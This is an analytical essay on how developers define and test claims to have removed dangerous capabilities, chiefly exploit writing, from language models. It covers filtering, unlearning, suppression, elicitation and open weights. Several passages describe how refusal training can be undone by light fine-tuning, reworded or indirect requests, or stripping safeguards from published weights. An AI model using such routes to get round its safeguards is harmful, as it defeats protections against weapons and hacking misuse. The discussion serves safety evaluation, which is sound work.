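# What Counts as One Capability When a Developer Promises to Remove It

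## What a removal promise says and the five units it can use

Developers of large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code on request, sometimes announce that they have removed a dangerous ability from a model before releasing it. Most of these abilities could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into computers. Such an announcement is a removal claim, meaning a statement that a given model lacks a given capability under given conditions. A capability is something a model would reliably succeed at if someone had it try, under stated conditions such as which tools it has and how many attempts it gets.

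These claims are hard to judge because there is no agreed rule for what counts as *one* capability. Suppose a developer deletes every security manual and research paper from the training material and says "we removed the hacking capability". This could be true of a body of knowledge but false of a task, because the model might still break into a computer by reasoning from what it knows about ordinary programming. Another developer might leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse anyone who seems to be planning an attack, which changes little besides whom the model helps.

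Researchers don't use the word "capability" any more consistently. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task, but the realistic capabilities it tries to separate are bodies of text: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. *SCALPEL* (2026), which describes a method for removing chosen abilities from a small model, calls its 24 items, including world knowledge, "language tasks" in one place and "capability domains" in another. This inconsistency does little harm in a paper, because readers can look up what the researchers trained and tested, but readers of a public promise often have only the capability's name.

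### Training, filtering and unlearning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books, papers and program code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as sample answers or programming problems that a computer can mark automatically. The model can gain an ability at either stage, even if nobody intended it to.

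A developer who wants to remove an ability can use data filtering before training or unlearning afterward. In data filtering, the developer leaves chosen documents out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. Moonshot AI did this with security material for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). In unlearning, the developer alters the finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, for instance by training it to make the correct answers less likely. Both methods require a forget set, the data or tests that represent what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. The choice of unit has practical consequences here because somebody has to decide which set each document or test goes into.

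Much of the material is hard to sort this way because it is dual use, meaning that it serves both harmful and beneficial ends. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacture, which draws on some of the same knowledge as biological weapons. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that computer security professionals depend on detailed information about software weaknesses, and that a model without it may fail to recognise and avoid similar weaknesses elsewhere.

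### One exploit, five units

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to do this. Suppose a vendor has published a notice about a flaw and a corrected version of the program, but many machines still run the old one. Someone who wants a working exploit has to understand the notice, find the flaw in the code, write something that triggers it, then test and revise until the attack succeeds. A developer who promises that a model cannot help with this could mean any of five things.

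| Unit | What it picks out in the example | What the developer would take away |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A working exploit for a known flaw | Worked examples and graded exercises in exploit writing |
| Knowledge domain | Security literature | Vulnerability notices, papers, manuals, accounts of past attacks |
| Skill | Reading code, debugging, planning | Programming and problem-solving material of almost every kind |
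| Intent | Attacking rather than defending | The model's compliance with requests that look hostile |
| Tool use | Running code against a target | Access to a terminal, a network or a target machine |

*Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* (Petersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) offers an official vocabulary for tasks, knowledge and skills. It defines a task as an activity directed toward an organisation's objectives, knowledge as "a retrievable set of concepts within memory", and a skill as "the capacity to perform an observable action". It was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to describe the work of human security staff, so the definitions fit a language model only by analogy, but two features of the scheme carry over well. One piece of knowledge or one skill can serve many tasks, and a single task may need several of each, so removing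 knowledge or a skill to prevent one task will probably affect others. Task descriptions also leave out the objective, because the same activity can serve different ones, which is a good reason to list intent separately.

As a task, the exploit is an end result, which a tester can check by giving the model the flaw and a copy of the software on a sealed-off machine, then seeing whether the code works. Removing this task does not remove related ones, so the model may still find flaws that nobody has reported or write a convincing email to steal a password. It may also get most of the way to the exploit. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tracks how many milestones a model reaches in developing an exploit. A model that reaches every milestone but the last has failed the task, but a competent person could finish the exploit from there. The developer also needs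 to state how broad the task is, because "it cannot exploit this flaw" is a far smaller promise than "it cannot exploit any published flaw".

A developer who works by knowledge domain sorts documents rather than outcomes. The developer removes notices of known flaws, conference papers and forum posts that analyze old attacks, but keeps everything about how programs and operating systems work. Barez and colleagues warn that a model might reconstruct exploits by combining basic programming concepts. The edge of the domain is also unclear, because ordinary software projects are full of notes about fixed bugs, and some of those bugs were security holes. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe the same problem in chemistry. Formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from a high-school curriculum, but removing all of high-school chemistry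 for that reason would probably be too broad. They add that users can put missing information back by typing it into the prompt, which is easy for a known flaw because the notice is public.

Skills are harder to locate in the training data, because a model can learn a skill like debugging from nearly all the code it sees. Removing code reading, debugging and planning would ruin the model's ability to program, which is what many customers want it for. The model could still explain how the flaw works and which versions of the software have it, so it might pass a written exam in hacking while being unable to hack. Some narrower skills, such as turning a crash into control of the program, may have little use outside attacks. A promise to remove only those would do less damage to the model's usefulness, but it would also cover less.

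Intent makes no difference to the code. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its own systems, may prove that the old version needs replacing by writing the same exploit a criminal would. A developer who removes "offensive hacking" in this sense trains the model to refuse requests that look hostile, or puts a filter in front of it, and keeps the knowledge, the skills and the task for everyone else. The model still has the capability as defined above, because it would succeed if set to work. The developer also cannot see intent reliably. Bogen and colleagues stress that harm depends on what users already know and what they do with an answer, neither of which is a property of the model. Their example is a user who has most of what is needed to make a toxic molecule but lacks one detail that is innocuous on its own. An attacker with a half-finished exploit could likewise ask a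 question about computer memory that any student might ask.

Tool use means taking actions, such as opening a terminal, running a program or sending traffic across a network, rather than writing text. To remove it, the developer mostly withdraws permission. Roland and colleagues cite the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its job requires. A model that reviews code for style, for example, does not need to contact outside machines. Without somewhere to run its code, a model cannot test and revise it, which may determine whether it succeeds at a difficult exploit. It can still write code for a person to run, and anyone who reconnects the tools restores its ability to test and revise. A developer could also leave examples of tool use out of fine-tuning, but that weakens a skill, so the promise would then have to be about the skill.

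### When deletion leaves the ability in place

Of these units, the knowledge domain looks the easiest to handle with precision, because documents are countable things. There is even an exact standard for deleting them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should keep the term "machine unlearning" for this standard alone. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set within it, and *R* the rest. The reference point is a model trained from scratch on *R*, as if *F* had never existed. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between distributions of possible models. If Θ′ is the model after unlearning and Θ_R the model trained on *R* alone, unlearning succeeds to within a tolerance τ when

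Dist( L(Θ′), L(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ

where L stands for the distribution of each model and Dist for some chosen measure of the distance between distributions. Exact unlearning means that the two distributions are identical.

This formula does not mention what the model can do. Let *F* be an archive of exploit write-ups. If the model would learn to write exploits from the remaining data anyway, a flawless deletion leaves that ability intact and still meets the standard. If the ability came from the archive, it must be removed, along with any beneficial uses that came from the same source. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for competence that a model gains from *F* and can apply beyond the examples in *F*. Their illustration is a model trained without permission on another system's worked mathematics. Checking that the model no longer answers those problems proves little if it remains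 better at mathematics in general.

Yoon and colleagues also hold that a request to "forget harmful behavior" is not a deletion request, because somebody must first choose whether to block only step-by-step instructions for a weapon or the broadly relevant chemistry too, and the training data cannot settle that choice. A critic could reply that the distinction makes no practical difference in many products, where the risk lies in what users can get out of the system and it is enough that the system reliably gives no answer. Yoon and colleagues concede this where the aim is only to control outputs. The reply is sound as long as the developer controls how people access the model.

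### Removed or only suppressed

A capability is suppressed when a model no longer shows it but still has it, so someone can bring it out again. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, treats suppression as the more pragmatic aim, since true removal often requires changing all of a model's weights and may make the model less useful. Suppression can act on the prompt, the model's internal activity, or the scores from which it picks its next word. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, ranks the possible outcomes. At the lowest level, the model stops producing the unwanted output under standard prompts. At higher levels, the knowledge is weaker but still present. At the highest level, true forgetting, the removal would hold even against an adversary who has the weights. A model that says nothing about exploits could be at any of these levels.

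Telling the rungs apart takes elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on a small fixed sample of the forgotten material and measure how much of the lost performance returns. In their dual-use experiments, the sample is 512 passages, or roughly half a million tokens (words and pieces of words). They reason that a suppressed ability should return quickly, while a model that never had it must learn it from the beginning. They describe the sample as the budget of a limited adversary and expect even filtered models to recover partially if the budget is much larger. A removal claim is therefore incomplete unless the developer states the level of effort it covers.

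The unit also determines what a tester should try to elicit. A tester checking a claim about the security domain may only need to ask questions and retrain the model a little on security text. Testing a claim about the exploit-writing task requires giving the model the vulnerability notice, a debugger and many attempts, because a real attacker would have them.

### Open weights

CTC Sentinel (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and further train them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does limited damage. With open weights, the developer no longer controls most of the layers after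 training. Bogen and colleagues note that such a model cannot include system-level guardrails, so whoever builds a product on it has to add them.

Publishing a model's weights affects the five units unequally. If the model stays closed, the developer can enforce limits on intent or tools because it monitors requests and grants permissions. People who download the weights choose their own tools and can try to train the refusals away. Only promises about tasks, knowledge domains and skills could still hold after publication, and only if the developer has removed the capability rather than suppressed it.

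A mistake about the boundary is also permanent once the weights are published. If the developer of a closed model finds that the filter missed those bug-fix notes, and that the model writes exploits after all, it can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Neither works for published weights because, as the trade news site Forkast noted about an earlier Moonshot model, others can mirror the files and users can quickly strip out the safeguards. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that relied on the promise would fail and could not be repaired. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to settle what counts as the capability, and test for everything that definition covers, before releasing the weights.

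## What it means for a model to have or lack a capability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what shows on a particular occasion. A claim to have removed a capability is about competence, but a tester can observe only performance. A model can fail a test of something it is able to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has had only pretraining, which may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the competence being tested. A model can also pass a test of something it cannot do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe models that do well on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and then fail trivial variations of it. Such a model may have seen similar questions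 in training or picked up on a superficial pattern.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a capability, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has the capability to do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since used this definition in a general scheme for testing AI systems.

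### Success when the model tries

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapted an old account of human ability called the conditional analysis. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abilities* is that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This explains why someone who never goes near a pool may still be able to swim.

Harding and Sharadin object to a simpler account, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. They think most people who build and test models work with this idea, but they argue that success can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. They also cite BERT, an older language model that did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from a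 set of premises. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell when researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts failed.

Their definition therefore adds a condition. A model can do X if and only if, in some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across test cases: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at X, then the model succeeds at X. Being "directed at" X replaces trying and does not imply that the model wants anything.

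Harding and Sharadin propose checking whether an output was an attempt at X by changing the input in two ways. A change relevant to X should alter the output, and an irrelevant change should not. If a model is really adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but writing "plus" instead of "+" should not. The model told to say 57 fails because it still says 57 when the numbers change. With exploits, a tester could alter the flaw in the target program and, separately, rephrase the request. The test as written requires identical output after an irrelevant change, which suits sums better than exploits. Two exploits can look quite different and use the same flaw, so the tester would have to compare what they do. Harding and Sharadin accept that other tests may be needed. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions, so some questions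 may require evidence from inside the model.

In the full procedure, a tester runs many test cases under several sets of conditions, discards every output that was not an attempt, and counts the successes among the rest. Discarding non-attempts makes a large difference for models that refuse requests. A model that turns down 95 of 100 requests for an exploit and writes working code for the other five has succeeded in every attempt. If it turns down all 100, the tester has learned nothing about its ability, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution whenever few attempts remain. They also apply this distinction to ordinary safety training, in which developers train a model on human ratings of its answers. This training makes the model much less likely to try harmful things, but there are several reasons to think it leaves the underlying ability in place, including that further training easily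 undoes its effect.

The definition includes reliability because a model can succeed by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It could in principle print a working exploit, but we wouldn't say that it can write one. How much reliability to require depends on the capability, and they note that for some harmful capabilities we may be concerned if the model exercises them in even one situation. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish two senses of "reliable". A dog that nearly always sits for its master but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit, because it is very likely to do so in the right conditions. The disposition is not robust, because the range of those conditions is narrow. Similarly, a developer could make a model's exploits fail more often or work in fewer conditions, and a developer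 who claims to have removed the capability should specify which of these they mean.

### Tests that stand for a capability

Before testing a model, the tester has to decide what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin call this choice an operationalisation construct, made up of a way of producing test cases, which they call queries, and a success condition for each. For example, to find out whether someone can spot forged Ming vases, a tester might show him real and fake vases and compare his verdicts with the known answers, or might ask him to list the features that reveal a forgery. For exploits, a query could be a vulnerability notice with a copy of the software, and success could mean that the model's code works on that copy. The query could also be a written question about the flaw, and success could mean matching a known correct answer. Both tests might be labelled "exploit writing",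 though a model could pass either one and fail the other.

Construct validity is the degree to which results on a test bear on the capability that the tester cares about. Showing someone vases from the Yuan dynasty says something about his eye for Ming forgeries only if the two are similar enough. Harding and Sharadin list several signs of a valid construct:

- It looks like a good match for the capability (face validity).
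- It gives the same results as other tests of that capability (convergent validity).
- It is sufficiently distinct from tests of different capabilities (divergent validity).
- It resembles the circumstances in which the model will be used (ecological validity).

When a test is used to support a removal claim, its ecological validity depends on how well it matches the attacker's circumstances, which may include a debugger and plenty of time. The test also needs divergent validity, because if a test of exploit writing mostly measures general programming, a low score may only mean that the model is a poor programmer.

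Harding and Sharadin use the term "operationalisation gap" for the difference between what a benchmark measures and the capability that matters in use. They expect some gap in every benchmark, especially for complex capabilities. For some capabilities, such as synthesising new pathogens, they doubt that any fixed benchmark would be suitable, partly because it would be dangerous to train a model that might have them. Testers then have to measure a proxy for the real concern. If a test demands something irrelevant that the model cannot do, a developer who wants to advertise the capability has a reason to fix the test, but one who wants to announce the capability's removal does not.

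### Where the model ends

The trained network in a language model takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each token that could come next, although people talk about the model as taking in and returning text. Other software splits the text into tokens, picks the next token from the scores, adds hidden instructions, filters requests and answers, and runs any code the model writes. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the network alone and treat everything else as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that a component belongs to the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. When the surrounding software becomes elaborate enough, for instance by chaining many calls to the network, they would treat the whole as a new model.

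If a filter catches every exploit a model is about to show its users, the combined system cannot supply exploits, but the network still can. Harding and Sharadin say that the filter masks the model's generic ability rather than removing it, so the model lacks only a deployment-specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player miles from a court and without a racquet still has the general ability to serve, but serving is not an option for her at the moment. A developer who says that "the model" cannot write exploits should therefore say whether it means the weights or the product.

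Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a different model because it changes the weights. But like Roland and colleagues, they treat a capability's return after a little fine-tuning as a sign that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard the capability is to elicit by the computing power required.

### What a removal claim has to state

On this analysis, a model has a capability if there is at least one set of conditions in which its attempts reliably succeed. To deny the capability is to say that no such conditions exist. A tester can establish that a capability is present by finding the right conditions, but cannot rule out every prompt that nobody has thought of. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* makes the same point about prompting and fine-tuning, which can reveal a capability but cannot rigorously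 establish that a model lacks it. Testing can support a denial only within limits, and the developer has to state them:

> Model *M* lacks capability *X* in the sense that, on every test case in *T*, under every condition in *C*, and after elicitation up to effort *E*, its success rate is below *τ*.

Here is the schema filled in for the exploit example, with invented values.

| Part of the claim | Coarse version | Fine version |
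|---|---|---|
| Capability *X* | Writing exploits for published flaws | Writing an exploit for one named flaw |
| Tests *T* | All flaws published before release; code must work on a sealed-off copy | That flaw alone; same requirement |
| Conditions *C* | Any prompt, with a terminal and a debugger | The same |
| Effort *E* | Two weeks of expert prompting; fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | The same |
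| Threshold *τ* | 1% of attempts on each flaw | 1% of attempts |

The effort is the hardest part to specify. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers should work about as hard as a motivated bad actor would. It also concedes that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is still an open question. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, would reduce the guesswork in prompting by having an optimisation algorithm search for the input, using the same mathematics that trained the model. Nordby argues that a model cannot hide its workings from this kind of search. That helps against concealment, but a search can still find nothing because it was too short or aimed at the wrong target.

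The choice of threshold also depends on whether an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, 300 independent attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of at least one working exploit. If the attacker loses nothing by failing, a threshold for the whole series would be more informative than one for a single attempt.

Some ways of trying should not count. If the tester pastes a finished exploit into the prompt and the model repeats it, the model has shown only that it can copy. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) discusses a parallel case. Lizzie faces 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she may press only one. She is able to press the winning button, but since she doesn't know which it is, it seems wrong to say that she is able to win. A prompt that works only because someone already had the answer is like telling Lizzie which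 button wins. Unlike Lizzie, however, an attacker with a copy of the target software can try every option and see what happens. A sensible rule would therefore count any way of trying that an attacker could find without already having the exploit.

In the schema, training a model to refuse reduces the number of attempts without reducing the share that succeed, and taking away its terminal shrinks *C*.

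### Coarse and fine denials

Let *s(q, c)* be the share of the model's attempts at test case *q* that succeed under conditions *c*, once the tester has put in the stated effort. The coarse denial says that

*s(q, c)* < *τ* for every *q* in *T* and every *c* in *C*.

The fine denial is the same claim about a smaller set of test cases *T′* inside *T*. Anything true of every case in *T* is true of every case in *T′*, so the coarse denial implies the fine one. The fine denial does not imply the coarse one, because a model that cannot exploit one flaw may be able to exploit another. A list of fine denials implies the coarse one only if together they cover every case in *T*. By the same reasoning, a denial becomes stronger as the conditions widen, the effort increases or the threshold falls.

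The implication depends on the word "every". Suppose that *T* contains 100 flaws and that the model always succeeds on four of them and never on the others. Its average success rate is 4%, so a developer that promised an average below 5% has kept its promise, but the fine denial is false for those four flaws. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success across test cases, so negating it gives only the weaker promise about overall performance. Because an attacker can choose which flaw to use, the case-by-case promise is the one worth having. It is also much harder to support, since a tester will normally check a sample of flaws and infer the rest.

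People who test and debug machine-learning models also use "capability" in a narrow sense. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) defines a capability as a fine-grained specification of behaviour that people expect from a model. For instance, a pedestrian detector should recognise people in wheelchairs and keep working in extreme weather. Engineers turn each specification into a set of test cases and measure how often the model fails.

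Yang and colleagues tried this on 100 models that judge whether a product review is positive. The models differed only in the random settings of their training and were about equally accurate on familiar reviews. On five of ten unfamiliar product categories, the capability tests significantly improved predictions of each model's accuracy, so they detected differences that overall accuracy did not show. The study also shows that tests with the same name can cover very different shares of the reviews. One version of the "negation" test, which looked for "not" and its contraction, covered 51.6% of the reviews, while another, which looked for words such as "never" and "nobody", covered 18.7%.

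*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models. It groups test items with similar conditions into "capability slices" and defines a capability as a consistent pattern over one or more slices. Failing a single item does not count as lacking a capability, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers.

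These specifications would be a good way to fill in *T*, but they set a minimum for what a model can do, while a removal claim sets a maximum. An engineer who wants the pedestrian detector to work can list the situations that matter and test those, but a developer who wants to rule out exploits also has to cover situations that nobody listed.

### Objections and rivals

Some philosophers would say that models cannot have abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents and says that mere objects have dispositions, as a glass is disposed to break. Harding and Sharadin reply that people already speak of non-agents this way, as when they say an enzyme is unable to digest certain proteins. Their analysis is meant to work whether or not models are agents, and little in a removal claim depends on that question.

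A more serious problem comes from people who cannot try. In a well-known case, someone with a phobia of red candy is offered a bowl of it. She seems unable to take a piece, yet she would succeed if she tried, because she would have to be free of the phobia to try. Harding and Sharadin see the same difficulty in a model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. Most people would say the training had removed the ability, but it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

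Mandelkern and colleagues repair the analysis by requiring some practically available action that would bring about the result if the person tried it. The phobic person has no such action available. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt this repair and suggest measuring how available an action is to a language model by the probability that the model produces it. By that measure, perfect refusal would count as removing the capability, but only under conditions where the model keeps refusing. Anyone who can fine-tune the weights can change those probabilities.

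The repair also covers things people can do only indirectly. A healthy man can breathe normally for five minutes if he is working on something else, but not if he concentrates on doing so. Similarly, a model that refuses or fails at a request for an exploit might produce one when someone asks it for a test showing that a bug is fixed. A tester who asks only for exploits would miss this, so *C* should include indirect requests.

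In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace argue that even the repaired analysis is circular, because it explains what people can do in terms of other actions available to them, and so assumes an ability to perform basic actions such as raising an arm. They make the same objection to the philosopher David Lewis's account, which holds that someone is able to do a thing if a basic action would accomplish it and no obstacle stands in the way. For Lewis, an obstacle is something that would still prevent the action if circumstances were slightly different. Kearl and Wallace's objection concerns what abilities ultimately are. They allow that an account of when ability claims are true, which is all a tester needs, may take some abilities for granted. Lewis's idea still helps distinguish suppression from removal, because a refusal that disappears when the user rewords the request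 would not count as an obstacle.

Other definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline. Suppose one prompt in 100 makes a model write working exploits 90% of the time and the other 99 never do. The average is 0.9%, so the capability may not count as present under this definition, while on Harding and Sharadin's analysis the one good prompt is enough. *The Master Key Hypothesis* partly reduces this disagreement by calling a capability latent, not absent, if prompting can bring it out. A developer who used the average would therefore still have to describe the capability as latent, though a reader might expect it to be described as removed.

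*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* gives three more ways to define a capability. The first is by the set of inputs on which a model behaves like some target function, such as addition, which is close to naming *T* in the schema. The second is by whether part of the network can perform the computation, even if that part is never active. This would settle the case of the perfectly trained refuser, which would keep its capability as long as that part remained, but there are technical obstacles to applying the definition. The third, based on an approach from psychology, treats capabilities as hidden factors that explain why some models score higher than others, though these factors may not match anything people would recognise as a capability.

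*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also measures capability, and it predicts success by comparing a model's level of capability with the demands of each task. It treats propensity, what a model tends to do, as a separate quantity. A developer using this approach would claim that the model's level is below what exploit writing demands. That claim would cover many tasks at once, but it would fail for any exploit that turned out to be easier than the developer had estimated.

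## How tasks are built from skills, and what removing one skill does

A developer who removes a skill wants to block the tasks that need it. How many tasks the removal blocks, and whether they stay blocked, depends on how skills combine. Researchers have built several formal models of how skills combine, mostly to explain why language models gain new abilities as they grow, but this work also has implications for removal.

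### Skills and the texts that need them

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) describes language as a set of links between skills and short pieces of text, where a link means that a reader needs the skill to understand the text. One example is a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader has to work out who "they" refers to, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations.

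Arora and Goyal assume that every text needs the same number of skills, *k*, drawn at random from a very long list. They also assume that multiple-choice questions can reveal a model's misunderstandings of a text, and that errors on these questions rise and fall with the avoidable part of the model's prediction error. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can know which word a writer will choose next. They rely on experiments in which making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable error. From this they prove that if a model is reasonably good at single skills, one ten times larger will be at least as good at pairs of skills as the first is at single skills, and one a hundred times larger will be at least as good at groups of four.

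Ten thousand skills make about 400 trillion groups of four, so most of those groups cannot have appeared in training. A model that handles even a tenth of them must have learned to combine skills in ways it never saw. If a developer deletes every document in which certain skills appear together, the model may therefore still be able to combine them.

Arora and Goyal's theory has gaps that matter for removal. It does not describe what happens inside a model when it combines skills. They count each misreading against every skill the text needs, so their method can't identify which skill was missing. Their results also apply only to texts like those in training and cannot predict how fast competence grows within one specialised field.

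Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A model received a random topic and *k* random skills, and had to write a text on the topic that used all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Each model had three tries at a combination, and the best one counted.

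GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 52% of those with four and 29% of those with six. Meta's largest Llama 2 model did so on 28% of combinations of two skills and 2% of those with three. Even with six skills, GPT-4 earned 84% of the points for individual skills, so most of its failures must have come close to full marks.

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of the successful combinations were new. They made the test harder by leaving out common skills and giving no credit for any skill the answer named. GPT-4 still succeeded on 12% of five-skill combinations and 8% of six-skill combinations. They estimated that a large public training set of up to 50 billion sentences would contain at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones, so many of the successes were probably new. The estimate assumes that skills appear in text independently,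 which they verified only for pairs. The tasks were also exercises in rhetoric, which are very different from writing exploits.

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports fine-tuning models on texts that combine up to three skills, then testing them on combinations of four or five, or on skills that the fine-tuning never used. A tester could likewise ask an altered model to combine more skills than any example in the forget set does.

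### Learning in discrete pieces

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a network either has it or doesn't. They suppose that networks learn the most useful quanta first and that usefulness falls off steeply, so that the *n*-th quantum helps with a share of predictions

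pₙ ∝ 1 / n^(1+α)

for some positive number α. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an avoidable error proportional to 1/n^α. This would explain why a model's average error falls smoothly as it grows, even though some abilities appear suddenly.

In this model, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. With *D* training examples, it learns the *n*-th quantum only if *D* × pₙ is at least τ. Under this assumption, a filter could miss some relevant documents and still prevent the network from learning the quantum, as long as fewer than τ examples remained. But harmless texts that use the quantum also count toward τ. Filtering out exploit write-ups might push a specialised trick below the threshold and leave debugging far above it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the same model,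 adds that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills. If so, training for longer on the filtered data would not bring the trick back.

Michaud and colleagues tested their idea on an artificial problem made up of 500 small tasks. Each task was to compute whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common task came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average error fell smoothly.

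The results were messier for real language. In a family of language models with up to 6.4 billion weights, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta, though the result would also fit a network with no discrete units. If they are right, removing one quantum would make many predictions slightly worse but might not remove any ability people would recognise.

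Later work has mostly kept the discrete units but disputed how networks learn them. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model usually underestimates how fast error falls with longer training. A rival "Domino" model, in which learning one skill triggers learning of the next, seems to fit published results better on this point, although both models fail in some cases. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) extends the links between skills and texts by adding advanced skills that require simpler ones first.

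*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds such prerequisites to the quanta model. A network learns a quantum sooner if many examples require it and if the network already has the parts to build it from. For instance, learning squaring and applying it three times may be easier than learning *x*⁸ directly.

Removing a prerequisite could be an efficient way to remove the skills that depend on it, so a developer who removed squaring might also remove the ability to compute *x*⁸. An experiment by Minniti and colleagues shows why this could fail. They trained networks on small logic problems in which a simple task formed part of a compound one. When the two tasks appeared about equally often, the networks learned the simple one first. When the compound task appeared five times as often, they mostly learned it first, apparently by a direct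 route. Removing the simple task from such a network might leave the compound one intact.

### How many tasks one missing skill blocks

If tasks draw their skills at random, as texts do in Arora and Goyal's theory, it is possible to count what a removal costs. Suppose that there are *N* skills, that every set of *k* skills makes one task, and that the developer removes *m* skills completely. A task survives only if all *k* of its skills are among the *N* − *m* that remain. The share of tasks blocked is therefore

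1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 100 skills and five per task, there are about 75 million tasks. Removing one skill blocks 5% of them, or nearly 3.8 million, and removing ten blocks about 42%.

| Skills per task (of 100) | Tasks blocked by removing one skill | Tasks blocked by removing ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 42% |
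| 10 | 10% | 67% |

The developer can block a particular dangerous task by removing just one of the skills it needs. Almost all of the 5% loss then falls on other tasks. Tasks that need many skills are the easiest to block, whether they are dangerous or useful.

Real skills are not equally common. Removing a skill blocks the share of tasks that need it, which is probably far larger for debugging than for turning a crash into control of a program. The best skill to remove is one that the dangerous tasks require and few others use, if such a skill exists. The calculation also assumes that no other skill can replace the missing one.

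### Weakening one step

Unlearning may weaken a skill without deleting it. Suppose that writing an exploit takes five steps: understanding the vendor's notice, finding the flaw in the code, triggering it, turning the crash into control of the program, and making the attack work reliably. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and all five must succeed. The chance of a working exploit is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If unlearning cuts the success rate at finding the flaw to 50%, the chance of a working exploit falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.5, or about 41%.

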